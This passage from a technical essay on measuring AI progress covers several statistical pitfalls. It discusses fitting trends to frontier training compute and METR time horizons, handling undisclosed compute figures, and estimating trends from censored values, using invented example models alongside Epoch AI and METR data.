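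| Curve | BIC, AlphaGo systems kept | Recent growth | BIC, AlphaGo systems left out | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 239.3 | 5.3x | 222.4 | 5.3x |
| Change of slope | 201.4 | 3.3x | 201.5 | 4.2x |
| Change of slope and jump | 195.1 | 4.4x | 203.2 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbola | 276.1 | | 261.6 | |

BIC scores are comparable only within a column, since the columns use different data. In both columns, both kinds of break score better than the single line by about 19 points or more, which is strong evidence that growth slowed. The rate after the slowdown is much less certain. Epoch AI prefers 4.2x, with a 90% interval from 3.6x to 4.9x, but without the AlphaGo systems, the version with a jump fits almost as well and gives 4.8x. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a best estimate of January 2018 and an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

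The two AlphaGo systems date from October 2017, close to the break, so they sit near the end of the early line and the start of the recent one, where points have high leverage on the slope. Their large values made growth look faster before the break and slower after it.

In a later data table, Epoch AI revised those values to 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4×10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero a year before it. By these figures, the two AlphaGo systems would have ranked only fifth and tenth in training compute at their release. They would no longer be outliers, so it would hardly matter whether the fit included them.

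Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that developers before 2018 had far more computing power available than they used, so they could scale up quickly until training runs passed about 10²² FLOP and began to require large dedicated clusters.

The result does not depend much on the choice of ten models. Epoch AI describes testing the top N models for every N from 1 to 20. The published slopes, for N from 5 to 20, all fall between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, and a break was preferable to a single line for each of these N. But the groups overlap heavily, since the top 20 contains the whole top 5. The test provides little evidence about rules of a different kind, such as the older one that gave 3.7x.

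As a further check, Epoch AI extended its line from GPT-3 at 5x a year as well as at 4x.

| Growth rate from GPT-3 | March 2023 (GPT-4: 2×10²⁵) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra: 5×10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1×10²⁵ | 4×10²⁵ |
| 5x a year | 3×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ |

Every figure is within a factor of two of the actual value, but Epoch AI had estimated the growth rates from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Using only data up to June 2020, it found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives a range of about 2×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023. Gemini Ultra falls within that range, but the top of the range is fifteen times the bottom.

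Later estimates are similar. Another Epoch AI analysis found growth of 4.2x a year for the top 10 models, and the rate changed little when the analysis used the top 5 or top 15 or started in different years between 2017 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the latest rate as 5x a year since 2020, a log slope of 0.7, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The increase from 4.2x to 5x does not necessarily mean that growth sped up, because the newer estimate covers only language models, uses the top five and starts later. The 5x rate may also describe 2025 better than 2026, because the largest training run in Epoch AI's records is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, and many developers do not disclose their compute.

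### The starting date

The choice of starting date can change the slope even when the trend is perfectly steady, as the invented models show.

| First model in the fit | Number of models | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.564 | 3.7x |
| B | 6 | 0.623 | 4.2x |
| C | 5 | 0.480 | 3.0x |
| D | 4 | 0.640 | 4.4x |
| E | 3 | 0.400 | 2.5x |

An analyst who starts with D would report faster growth than one who starts with C, although the underlying trend is 4x in both cases. Short windows are unreliable because the standard error of the slope is the scatter divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)². This sum falls from 7 for all the models to 0.5 for the last three, so the same scatter produces an error 3.7 times as large. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year for notable models since February 2022, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

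In METR's data, the starting date makes an even larger difference. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a set of new time horizons based on more tasks, along with doubling times for three periods. The yearly growth factors in the table below are calculated from those doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year | Doubling time, old tasks (days) |
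|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6x | 195.8 (162–223) |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9x | 165.3 (129–211) |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 17x | 108.9 |

Each later start gives a faster growth estimate, whereas the estimates for the invented models scatter around one value. This could reflect a real acceleration, but the last row is based on few models and METR gave no interval for it. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* summarised the recent pace as a doubling every 3.5 months, or about 10x a year, well below the 17x implied by the last row.

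A single jump can also look like a lasting increase in the growth rate. If capability doubles once, halfway through a two-year window, and otherwise stays on its old trend, the slope of a line fitted to evenly spaced models rises by about 0.23 orders of magnitude per year. That would turn growth of 3.6x a year into about 6x. One reader of the essay thought METR's 80% horizons followed this pattern, with little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise up to o3, and then a return to the earlier slope.

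*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the later edition of METR's original paper, reports measurements of 12 frontier models and four near the frontier. In the January update, METR labelled 11 of its 14 re-measured models as state of the art. METR does not say outright in the announcement that its line goes through only state-of-the-art models, but it does say that it skipped some models because they were far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend. A weak model would change a line fitted through every measured model, so METR's line must leave such models out.

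These 11 are also not a complete list of leaders. METR warns against treating its results as a full record of the most capable models. It tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the line for the full series uses their old values. These are the earliest models and have very high leverage, so keeping their values fixed helps to explain why the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. The line since 2023 does not include them. The values for its oldest models, two versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, and the value for GPT-5, near the other end, rose by 55%, which both make the line steeper.

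All of METR's January figures also predate the correction of a modelling mistake. In March, METR (2026) reported that the fix had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. If the reduction had grown evenly from zero to 20% over two years, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen from 89 days to about 92. The correction therefore affects the doubling time much less than the choice of starting date does.

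### Quantile regression

Quantile regression is a compromise between following the average and following the maximum. It fits a line or curve that a chosen share of the models should fall below. With a share τ of 0.5, half the models lie below the line, and with τ of 0.98, only 2% lie above it. The method does this by weighting errors unequally:

- a model above the line costs τ times its distance from the line;
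- a model below the line costs (1 − τ) times its distance.

The fitted line minimizes the total penalty for models that lie off it. At τ = 0.98, a model above the line is penalized 49 times as much as one equally far below, so the line lies near the top of the data. Unlike a top-N rule, this method uses every model and needs no cut-off between frontier and other models. In a large dataset it also resists extreme values, because moving a model that is already above the line further up does not change the line.

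With little data, that resistance to outliers disappears. For the seven invented models, the line at τ = 0.98 passes through C and F and has a slope of 0.533. Adding the eighth model, with a value of 28.0, shifts the line to pass through that model and A and raises the slope to 0.8, or 6.3x a year. Least squares gives only 5.3x. Two per cent of eight models is less than one model, so not even one outlier can lie above the line.

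Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had enough data to use the method. They combined results for about 5,000 existing models, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, with some 2,400 new evaluations. They wanted to know what benchmark score developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute, the compute spent on a model's initial training. They used a slightly smoothed version of the loss function above, with τ = 0.98, rather than the highest observed score, because every family of models had outliers.

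The horizontal axis is the logarithm of compute, not the release date, so the slope of the boundary is not a yearly rate of progress. The boundary is an S-shaped curve, which suits scores that cannot exceed 100%. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives an attainable score of 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

To see whether the boundary moved over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked what share of the models in the next period fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That tolerance is loose, because the share of new models above the boundary could be anywhere from zero to 4%, twice the intended 2%.

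On MATH Level 5, by contrast, more new models than expected exceeded the earliest boundary, so developers were getting better results from the same compute. In a separate statistical model based on parameter count, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%.

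Applied to release dates, the method could track the upper edge of Epoch AI's notable models. With 428 models, a line at τ = 0.98 would leave about nine above it. However, adding hundreds of small models to the database would lower the line even if the frontier had not changed, a weakness Cottier and colleagues saw in rules based on percentiles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work. The attainable score could lie above their boundary if their data contain too few models from an unusually effective family.

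### What a confidence interval leaves out

For the seven invented models, the standard error of the slope is 0.097, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.81, or growth from 2.1x to 6.5x a year. The interval contains the true slope, and it is reliable because the invented trend is a straight line and all seven models belong in the fit. With real data, the analyst has to choose the models, the window and the curve, and the interval usually leaves out the uncertainty in those choices.

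Epoch AI and METR both calculate many of their intervals by bootstrap. They resample their data at random, with repeats allowed, and refit the line, hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the resulting slopes gives the interval. Epoch AI resamples models, whereas Kwa and colleagues at METR resampled groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, and then individual attempts.

In METR's study, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The interval shows how the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks but the same models. Much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out in the slope, so they trusted their slope more than the horizon of any single model. However, the interval does not show the effect of leaving out a model. Among the seven invented models, leaving out A raises the slope from 0.56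 to 0.62, and leaving out B lowers it to 0.50.

The choice of which period to fit can move the estimated doubling time outside its confidence interval. METR's interval for the full series on the old tasks starts at 162 days, and its interval since 2023 on the new tasks ends at 161, so the two do not overlap.

The choice of curve matters most for forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum analysis, fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months that applies only if the straight line is the right curve.

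Epoch AI's 2024 study recommended a growth range of 4x to 5x a year, based on several ways of choosing models. This range is more informative than the interval around any one slope, but it excludes the 3.7x from Epoch AI's older rule and the 3.3x with the AlphaGo systems included.

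## Missing compute figures and models nobody outside has measured

A tracker can use only models that have a value, and many frontier models have none. How much harm this does depends on why the values are missing.

### Why a value is missing

If developers decided by coin toss whether to publish their compute, the unpublished values would be what statisticians call missing completely at random. A line fitted to the published half would have no systematic error, but its slope would be less certain because there would be fewer models. The running maximum would still tend to be too low. With the scatter of 0.2 used earlier, the highest of ten models is on average 0.066 log units below the highest of twenty.

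Values can also be missing for reasons that other known facts explain. Statisticians call these values "missing at random", although the gaps follow a pattern. Suppose twenty models come out in one year. Ten are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and average 25.5 on the log scale. The other ten are closed and average 26.1. If developers publish compute for all the open-weight models but only three of the closed ones, the thirteen published values average 25.64, while the true average is 25.8. An analyst can correct this by averaging each group separately and giving the two groups equal weight, which yields 25.8 as long as the three published closed models are typical of all ten.

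The correction fails if the size of a value affects whether the developer publishes it, in which case the hidden values are "missing not at random". Suppose closed developers publish figures only for their smaller models, and the three published values average 25.8. The corrected average would then be 25.65, which is still too low. Nobody can detect this problem from the published figures, because they would be the same if the seven hidden models were no larger than the other three.

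This is the main danger at the frontier, where the trackers depend on the largest models. Developers may be most reluctant to publish the training compute of those models, because rivals could use it to estimate their spending. Suppose the developers of the seven invented models publish compute only up to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that only A to D have values. The running maximum reaches 25.9 in year 1 and stays there, however fast compute grows after that. An analyst who knew about the rule could at least treat each unpublished value as "above 26". An analyst who did not know about it could not tell whether compute had stopped growing or developers had stopped publishing it.

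Small models can also be left out of the data because of their size. Epoch AI expects its projected counts of models above a fixed compute threshold to be too low once the threshold is well below the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be considered notable or publicly documented. Models that a developer uses only internally, as Anthropic has done with some of its own, may have no public entry at all, which would make them truncated rather than missing.

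### One undisclosed model

Suppose now that only model F's compute is undisclosed. The running maximum at year 2.5 is then 26.2 instead of 26.7. Half a year later, G raises it to 26.6, which reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1. The fitted line's slope falls from 0.564 to 0.517, and its level at year 3 falls from 26.75 to 26.63.

A missing model can never raise the maximum, but it can raise the slope:

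| Undisclosed | Maximum at year 2.5 | Maximum at year 3 | Fitted slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0.564 | 3.7x |
| F | 26.2 | 26.6 | 0.517 | 3.3x |
| C | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0.589 | 3.9x |
| G | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0.623 | 4.2x |
| F and G | 26.2 | 26.2 | 0.540 | 3.5x |

Model C was unusually large for its date, just as F was. But C came out in the first half of the series, so hiding it lowers the early end of the line and makes the line steeper. In general, losing a model changes the slope by

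−(t − t̄) × e / [(1 − h) × Σ(t − t̄)²]

where *e* is the model's distance above the line fitted to the complete data and *h* is its leverage. For F, this is −(1.0 × 0.236)/(0.714 × 7), or −0.047. For C, the time difference is negative, so the slope rises by 0.025. G lies below the line and near its end, and losing it also makes the line steeper.

The last row of the table is closest to what happens when a whole field stops publishing. In that row, the maximum at year 3 is 0.6 below the true level of 26.8. A line through A to E, extended to year 3, comes much closer at 26.68, but only because the invented trend never changes. The line uses no data from the last year, so it would give the same answer if growth had stopped after E.

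### Which figures are missing

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to relate the capability of AI systems to their training compute and found too few systems with both figures. He then audited the public record itself, as it stood on 12 August 2026, for 62 systems. (He also tested how well scores carry over from one version of a benchmark to the next.) His counts give the following breakdown:

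| | Compute and METR horizon | Compute only | METR horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample, but for none of the 35 open-weight systems. Only closed systems have time horizons. As a result, only seven of the 62 systems have both figures, though each has at least one.

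Costa selected these systems partly because they had the records he needed and partly for their importance. The percentages therefore describe his sample, not all frontier models. This selection may also explain why none of the systems lacks both figures. He lists four known systems he left out and warns that the list may be incomplete.

He thinks analysts probably can't safely ignore the gaps, because disclosure varies with access type, developer and date. Analysts know all three, so in principle they could extend the correction for open-weight and closed models to cover them. But the correction needs at least a few published values in every group, and his sample has none for closed models released in 2026. Any figure for that group has to come from an assumption about how it compares with older closed models or with open-weight ones.

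Capability figures have a different weakness, which is that most come from one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative measurements in Costa's record, 52 come from METR, which gives a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each of 26 systems. So whether a frontier model has a capability figure in this record depends largely on METR's capacity and priorities.

Disclosure is incomplete even among developers who release their models' weights. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open-weight or open-source releases against 24 pretraining criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford assessment of what AI developers make public. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the total score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Releases lost credit for a criterion 38 times and gained it 28 times.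 The four criteria on compute accounted for ten of the losses and six of the gains.

Only two of the 41 releases fully met the criterion on the compute used for final training, yet Costa found that all 35 open-weight systems in his sample have a compute figure. Outsiders can estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, even when developers publish little about it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion on data size.

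Islam and Zaman included no closed models, so their findings don't cover them. Their sample is also selective, because nearly every release needed a technical report to qualify. A lost point shows only that the newer release's documentation did not meet a requirement that the older release's met, so the developer may not have withdrawn anything. The assessment covers what was public in 2026, so older releases had more time to accumulate documentation, which may explain part of the decline.

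### Estimating undisclosed compute

When a developer publishes no compute figure, outsiders can often estimate one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes three methods. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip to train. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the total is 8.1×10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.35×10²² at 50%. The usual uncertainty about utilisation therefore changes the result by a factor of only 1.7. Other unknowns matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, didn't report which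 number format they used, and the choice of format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. For most language models, this means

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes, counted again each time the training repeats them. A parameter takes about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training adjusts it. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. If the developer publishes the total but not the active number, the estimate can be several times too high.

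The formula is approximate even with complete information. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most language models, describes a model with 213 million parameters trained on about 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0×10¹⁸, mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which require no arithmetic. The error is 0.14 in log units, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

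If there is too little information for either calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. It checks the result by leaving out some of the benchmarks and combines it with anything known about the developer's resources. This method works best when the models are similarly efficient. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so.

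Using compute estimates derived from models' scores to explain capability is circular. These models will lie close to the curve that relates scores to compute because their compute figures were derived from it, so the more of them an analyst includes, the more closely compute seems to determine capability. If a model scores well because of a better algorithm, its compute estimate will be too high, but the model will still lie near the curve. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving these estimates out of such analyses, and its database records the method behind each one.

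The accuracy grades introduced earlier are 90% confidence intervals. A figure can be graded "Confident", meaning within a factor of 3, even if it rests on a guess about utilisation. "Speculative" estimates, with a factor of about 31, mostly rest on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time. GPT-4's estimate is graded "Speculative" because Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports. Its compute is estimated at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the interval runs from 6×10²³ to 6×10²⁶. The true uncertainty may be smaller, since each grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and data size. Even so, the trend line that came within a factor of two of GPT-4 was compared with an estimate rather than a measured value.

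Errors matter most near a legal threshold. Epoch AI includes Aramco's Metabrain AI in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, based on a low-precision estimate of 1.1×10²⁵. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would not belong on the list.

### GPT-5 and a maximum that stopped rising

Although large models may go undisclosed, a flat stretch in the maximum training compute can reflect a real pause in growth. GPT-5 is an example. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Filling in the trend value for GPT-5 would have added a false record,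 twice as high as Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the training that follows pretraining. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason through problems let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI could not yet apply them at GPT-4.5's scale without more experiments and data, and competition left it little time.

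To illustrate the saving, Epoch AI compares a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with one that cost $20 million and $2 million. The second model costs about a ninth as much in total but performs equally well. If compute is proportional to cost, estimating the second model's compute from benchmark scores and older models would give a figure about nine times too high. Such estimates could therefore have hidden the change that made GPT-5 smaller.

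The conclusion applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear how to count the compute used by a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. A developer's total use of compute can therefore grow rapidly even if the largest final training runs stop growing.

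By September 2026, Grok 4 had held the record for training compute in Epoch AI's data for fourteen months. At 5x a year, the largest run would have grown about 6.5-fold in that time. In 2025, Epoch AI had expected training compute to resume its earlier growth, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. The closed 2026 releases in Costa's sample have no compute figures, so we can't tell from the flat maximum whether growth resumed.

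Missing values also weaken the earlier rule that a year without a record is fairly good evidence of a slowdown. With complete data, a slope of 0.6 and a scatter of 0.2, the chance of such a year was 2%. If from some date only one new model in ten, chosen at random, has a known value, the chance rises to about 18%. That is slightly more than the 15% chance when the data are complete but growth is half as fast. The chance is higher still if the largest models are the most likely to be missing.

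### Late entries

Some values are missing only because nobody has entered them yet. In its September 2025 documentation, Epoch AI said that it generally adds major models within two weeks of release and others periodically, when it reviews the literature. An automated search for new models runs weekly, but the most recent months still have fewer entries than they will a year later. For this reason, one forecast of how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds left 2024 data out of its fit.

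Because of the delay, recent entries are disproportionately major models, which are likely to be larger than the ones still to be added. A line fitted to all notable models may therefore be too high at its recent end and too steep. As long as major models' compute figures are added with them, the delay has less effect on the running maximum and the top-N rule, because major models are added quickly. If a developer publishes a technical report months after a release, the maximum changes retroactively.

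In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg publishes a monthly chart of the running maximum, based on Epoch AI's database, and warns that recent values may change. The chart places each model in the month it was published, even if its compute estimate became available later, so it can show a record in a month when nobody outside the developer knew about it.

Leaving out the latest year avoids the problem but discards the data that would show a recent change. Alternatively, an analyst can correct for the usual delay. Suppose older copies of a database show that only 40% of a quarter's models are present when the quarter ends. Eight entries at that point suggest a final total of about 20. This method estimates how many models are missing but not their sizes, and the estimate will be wrong if the database's staff have become faster or slower at adding models.

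### Bounds, repeated imputation and past versions

The most cautious way to handle a missing value is to try the lowest and highest plausible figures. Suppose outside evidence puts F's value between 26.0 and 27.5. F came out one year after the average date of the seven models, so raising its value by 0.1 raises the slope by 0.1/7. The slope then lies between 0.46 and 0.68, or 2.9x to 4.8x a year, and the maximum at year 3 lies between 26.6 and 27.5. With several missing models, the steepest line comes from giving the early ones their lowest values and the late ones their highest. Each additional gap widens the range, so this approach soon becomes uninformative.

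Hardware can provide an upper limit on a model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre it knows of, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak in the usual 16-bit format. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 2.4×10²⁷ FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4. A longer run, or one spread over several sites, could exceed that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the total capacity of five leading developers. These totals include chips used for research and for serving users, so they give a looser limit, but one that still holds if a developer trains across several sites.

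Multiple imputation gives a range of likely results instead of extreme ones. The analyst fills the gap several times with different plausible values, fits a line each time and combines the results. For F, the line through the other six models predicts 26.37. Five random values around this prediction might be 26.0, 26.2, 26.4, 26.5 and 26.7, which give slopes from 0.46 to 0.56, with an average of 0.516. To get the combined standard error, the analyst adds the average squared standard error of the five fits to (1 + 1/5) times the variance of the five slopes, then takes the square root, which gives 0.101.

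Leaving F out gives almost the same slope, 0.517, with a standard error of 0.104, so the imputation adds almost no information here. Filling the gap once with 26.37 also gives 0.517, but with a standard error of only 0.085, because the calculation treats a guess as a measurement.

None of these versions corrects for a value that is missing because it is large. To do that, the analyst has to shift the imputed values upwards by an assumed amount. The data can't determine that amount, but the analyst can calculate how large a shift would change a conclusion. Raising the slope from 0.516 to 0.6 takes a shift of about 0.59, which means F would have used nearly four times as much compute as estimated from the other models. Someone who knows the developer's hardware can judge whether that is plausible.

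The same method can handle values that are present but uncertain. If errors in the log values are normally distributed, the 90% interval of a "Speculative" estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9. If F's value were such an estimate, this error alone would add an uncertainty of 0.13 to the slope, more than the standard error of 0.097 from the scatter of all seven models.

Trackers should also keep every past version of their series. A value can change because someone added a model late, revised an estimate or changed a definition, and the latest version doesn't show which. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in June 2024 staff began defining the database's confidence grades as 90% intervals, and that in May 2025 they clarified the criterion for marking a model as frontier. Such notes explain changes in definition, but an analyst needs the old data to see how the values changed.

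A fair test of a tracker also needs the old versions. If F's developer publishes the model's compute at year 3.5, the corrected series will show a maximum of 26.7 at year 2.5, but a tracker working at year 2.5 had only 26.2. A test on the corrected series would credit the tracker with detecting F's record a year before it could have.

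## Estimating a trend from values known only to lie beyond a limit

A censored value contains less information than an exact figure but more than a missing one. Suppose no method can measure the compute of the seven invented models beyond 26.5 on the log scale. The analyst then records models F and G, at 26.7 and 26.6, as "at least 26.5" and keeps the exact values for the other five. The estimated slope depends on how the analyst treats F and G.

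| Treatment of F and G | Slope | Growth per year | Level at year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in 26.5 for both | 0.514 | 3.3x | 26.63 |
| Drop both | 0.540 | 3.5x | 26.68 |
| Censored-data likelihood | 0.635 | 4.3x | 26.90 |
| *Exact values, for comparison* | 0.564 | 3.7x | 26.75 |
| *True trend* | 0.600 | 4.0x | 26.80 |

### Writing in the limit or dropping the model

Using the limit as a model's value can only understate that value. Here it lowers F by 0.2 and G by 0.1, which flattens the line because both models come late in the series. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope would average about 0.52 over many such samples. The error also grows with time. If two more models are added at years 3.5 and 4, and both are also recorded as "at least 26.5", the slope falls to 0.39, or 2.5x a year, even if the true trend continues at 4x.

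Dropping the censored models biases the fit, even though every remaining value is correct, because it removes models for being high. Those that remain near the limit tend to be the low ones. The true line is at 26.5 when F comes out, so a model released on that date has an even chance of staying below the ceiling. Models that do stay below it average 26.34, which is 0.16 under the line. Deletion discards F at its actual value of 26.7, which would have pulled the line up. If the value had been 26.3, F would have stayed in the fit and lowered the slope from 0.540 to 0.509.

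Amemiya's *Tobit Models* (1982), a survey of regression with limited data, shows that least squares is biased under both treatments. It also describes how to correct the bias from written-in limits by dividing the slope by the share of values that are not at the limit. For the invented models, this gives 0.514 × 7/5 = 0.72, or 5.2x a year, which is too steep. The correction works if the explanatory variable, here the release date, is normally distributed. Evenly spaced dates are not, and Amemiya warns against relying on the correction without knowing how it behaves in such cases.

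### The censored-data likelihood

A better method uses the bound "at least 26.5" directly. James Tobin introduced it to economics in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (Econometrica, 1958). He was studying what 735 households spent on durable goods. Many had spent nothing, and spending cannot be negative, so zero was a lower limit. The same reasoning applies to an upper limit.

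The method chooses the line and the amount of scatter that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given that line and scatter. The height of the line at a model's release is *m* = level + slope × time, and σ is the standard deviation of the scatter. The normal density φ is the height of the bell curve at a point, and Φ is the probability of falling below that point. The likelihood is the product of one factor per model.

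| What the analyst knows | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The value is exactly *y* | (1/σ) × φ((*y* − *m*)/σ) |
| The value is at least *c* | 1 − Φ((*c* − *m*)/σ) |
| The value is at most *c* | Φ((*c* − *m*)/σ) |
| The value lies between *l* and *u* | Φ((*u* − *m*)/σ) − Φ((*l* − *m*)/σ) |

The likelihood factor for an exact value is largest when the line passes through that value, so a line too far above or below it fits less well. For a value known only to be at least *c*, the factor is a tail probability, the chance that a model released on that date would exceed *c*. This probability is small for lines that pass well below *c* and nearly the same for all lines that pass far above it. The factor for an interval is the difference between two such probabilities, and it is larger for lines that pass through the interval. A wide interval adds little information, because many different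 lines give it a probability close to one. Nelson (1976), in *On a General Computer Algorithm for the Analysis of Models*, proposed a common form for models with one limit, two limits or ordered categories, so that analysts did not need a separate program for each.

For the seven invented models, the best line has a slope of 0.635 and the estimated scatter is 0.23. Under this line, F had a 64% chance of exceeding the ceiling and G had a 96% chance, so the chance that both exceeded it was about 62%. Under the flatter line fitted with 26.5 written in for F and G, that chance is only 20% with the same scatter.

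Amemiya describes an algorithm for finding the best line. It starts from a trial line, replaces each censored value with its expected value given that it lies above the limit, and refits by least squares, repeating the last two steps until the line stops changing. For F and G, the expected values settle at 26.72 and 26.92. F's true value was close to its estimate, but G's was 26.6. G had fallen below the trend and censoring hid this, so the censored fit is steeper than the fit to the exact values.

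The estimate of 0.635 is 0.035 too high, and the estimate from exact values is 0.036 too low. They are about as close to the true slope as each other only by luck, because the exact values contain everything in the censored data and more. A single sample of seven can't rank the methods. If model A's value had been 24.9 instead of 25.2, writing in the limit, the worst method, would have come closest with 0.579, while deletion would have given 0.66 and the likelihood about 0.71. The likelihood is still the better choice because its estimates converge on the true slope as the sample grows, provided its assumptions hold.

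Those assumptions matter more here than in an ordinary fit. Least squares on complete data still converges on the right line if the scatter isn't normal, if its width varies or if successive errors are related. According to Amemiya, a fit using the censored-data likelihood generally still converges only when the departure is related errors. Developers building on each other's work would therefore distort the line little, but compute estimates of varying accuracy could distort it more. If G's value were one of Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimates, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, its chance of exceeding the ceiling under the fitted line would be 67% instead of 96%. An analyst who knows the accuracy of each figure can give each model its own σ. The shape of the scatter above the ceiling is harder to check, because nobody observes any values there.

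### When every recent model is above the limit

In the example, the five exact values keep the slope within reasonable bounds, but they all date from the first two years, so they are evidence about recent growth only if the trend has stayed straight. To isolate the evidence from F and G, we can let the line bend at year 2, assuming a known level of 26.2 at that date and a scatter of 0.2.

| Slope after year 2 | Growth per year | F at least 26.5 | G at least 26.5 | Both |
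|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 7% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 16% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 4x | 50% | 93% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 10x | 84% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 100x | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slopes below 0.2 are unlikely, because they would produce two such readings less than 5% of the time. But there is no upper limit, because the likelihood keeps rising with the slope. Growth of 100x a year fits slightly better than 10x, and the best fit is infinitely steep. Any finite estimate of recent growth therefore has to come from an assumption about the curve.

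Adding more censored models does not improve the estimate. On the straight line fitted earlier, models released at years 3.5 and 4 would each have more than a 99.9% chance of exceeding 26.5, so two more readings of "at least 26.5" would leave the slope at about 0.635. The slope would be the same whether compute had stopped growing at 26.6 or had reached 30. Software would probably report a narrow confidence interval in both cases, because the calculation assumes that the trend is a straight line.

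The running maximum also stops at the ceiling. From year 2.5 its value is "at least 26.5", which is still true but can't rank F, G and the eighth model at 28.0, since all three get the same reading. METR had the same problem with time horizons above 16 hours. When the newest models exceed what a tracker can measure, neither method can detect a change of pace.

### A list of records is itself censored

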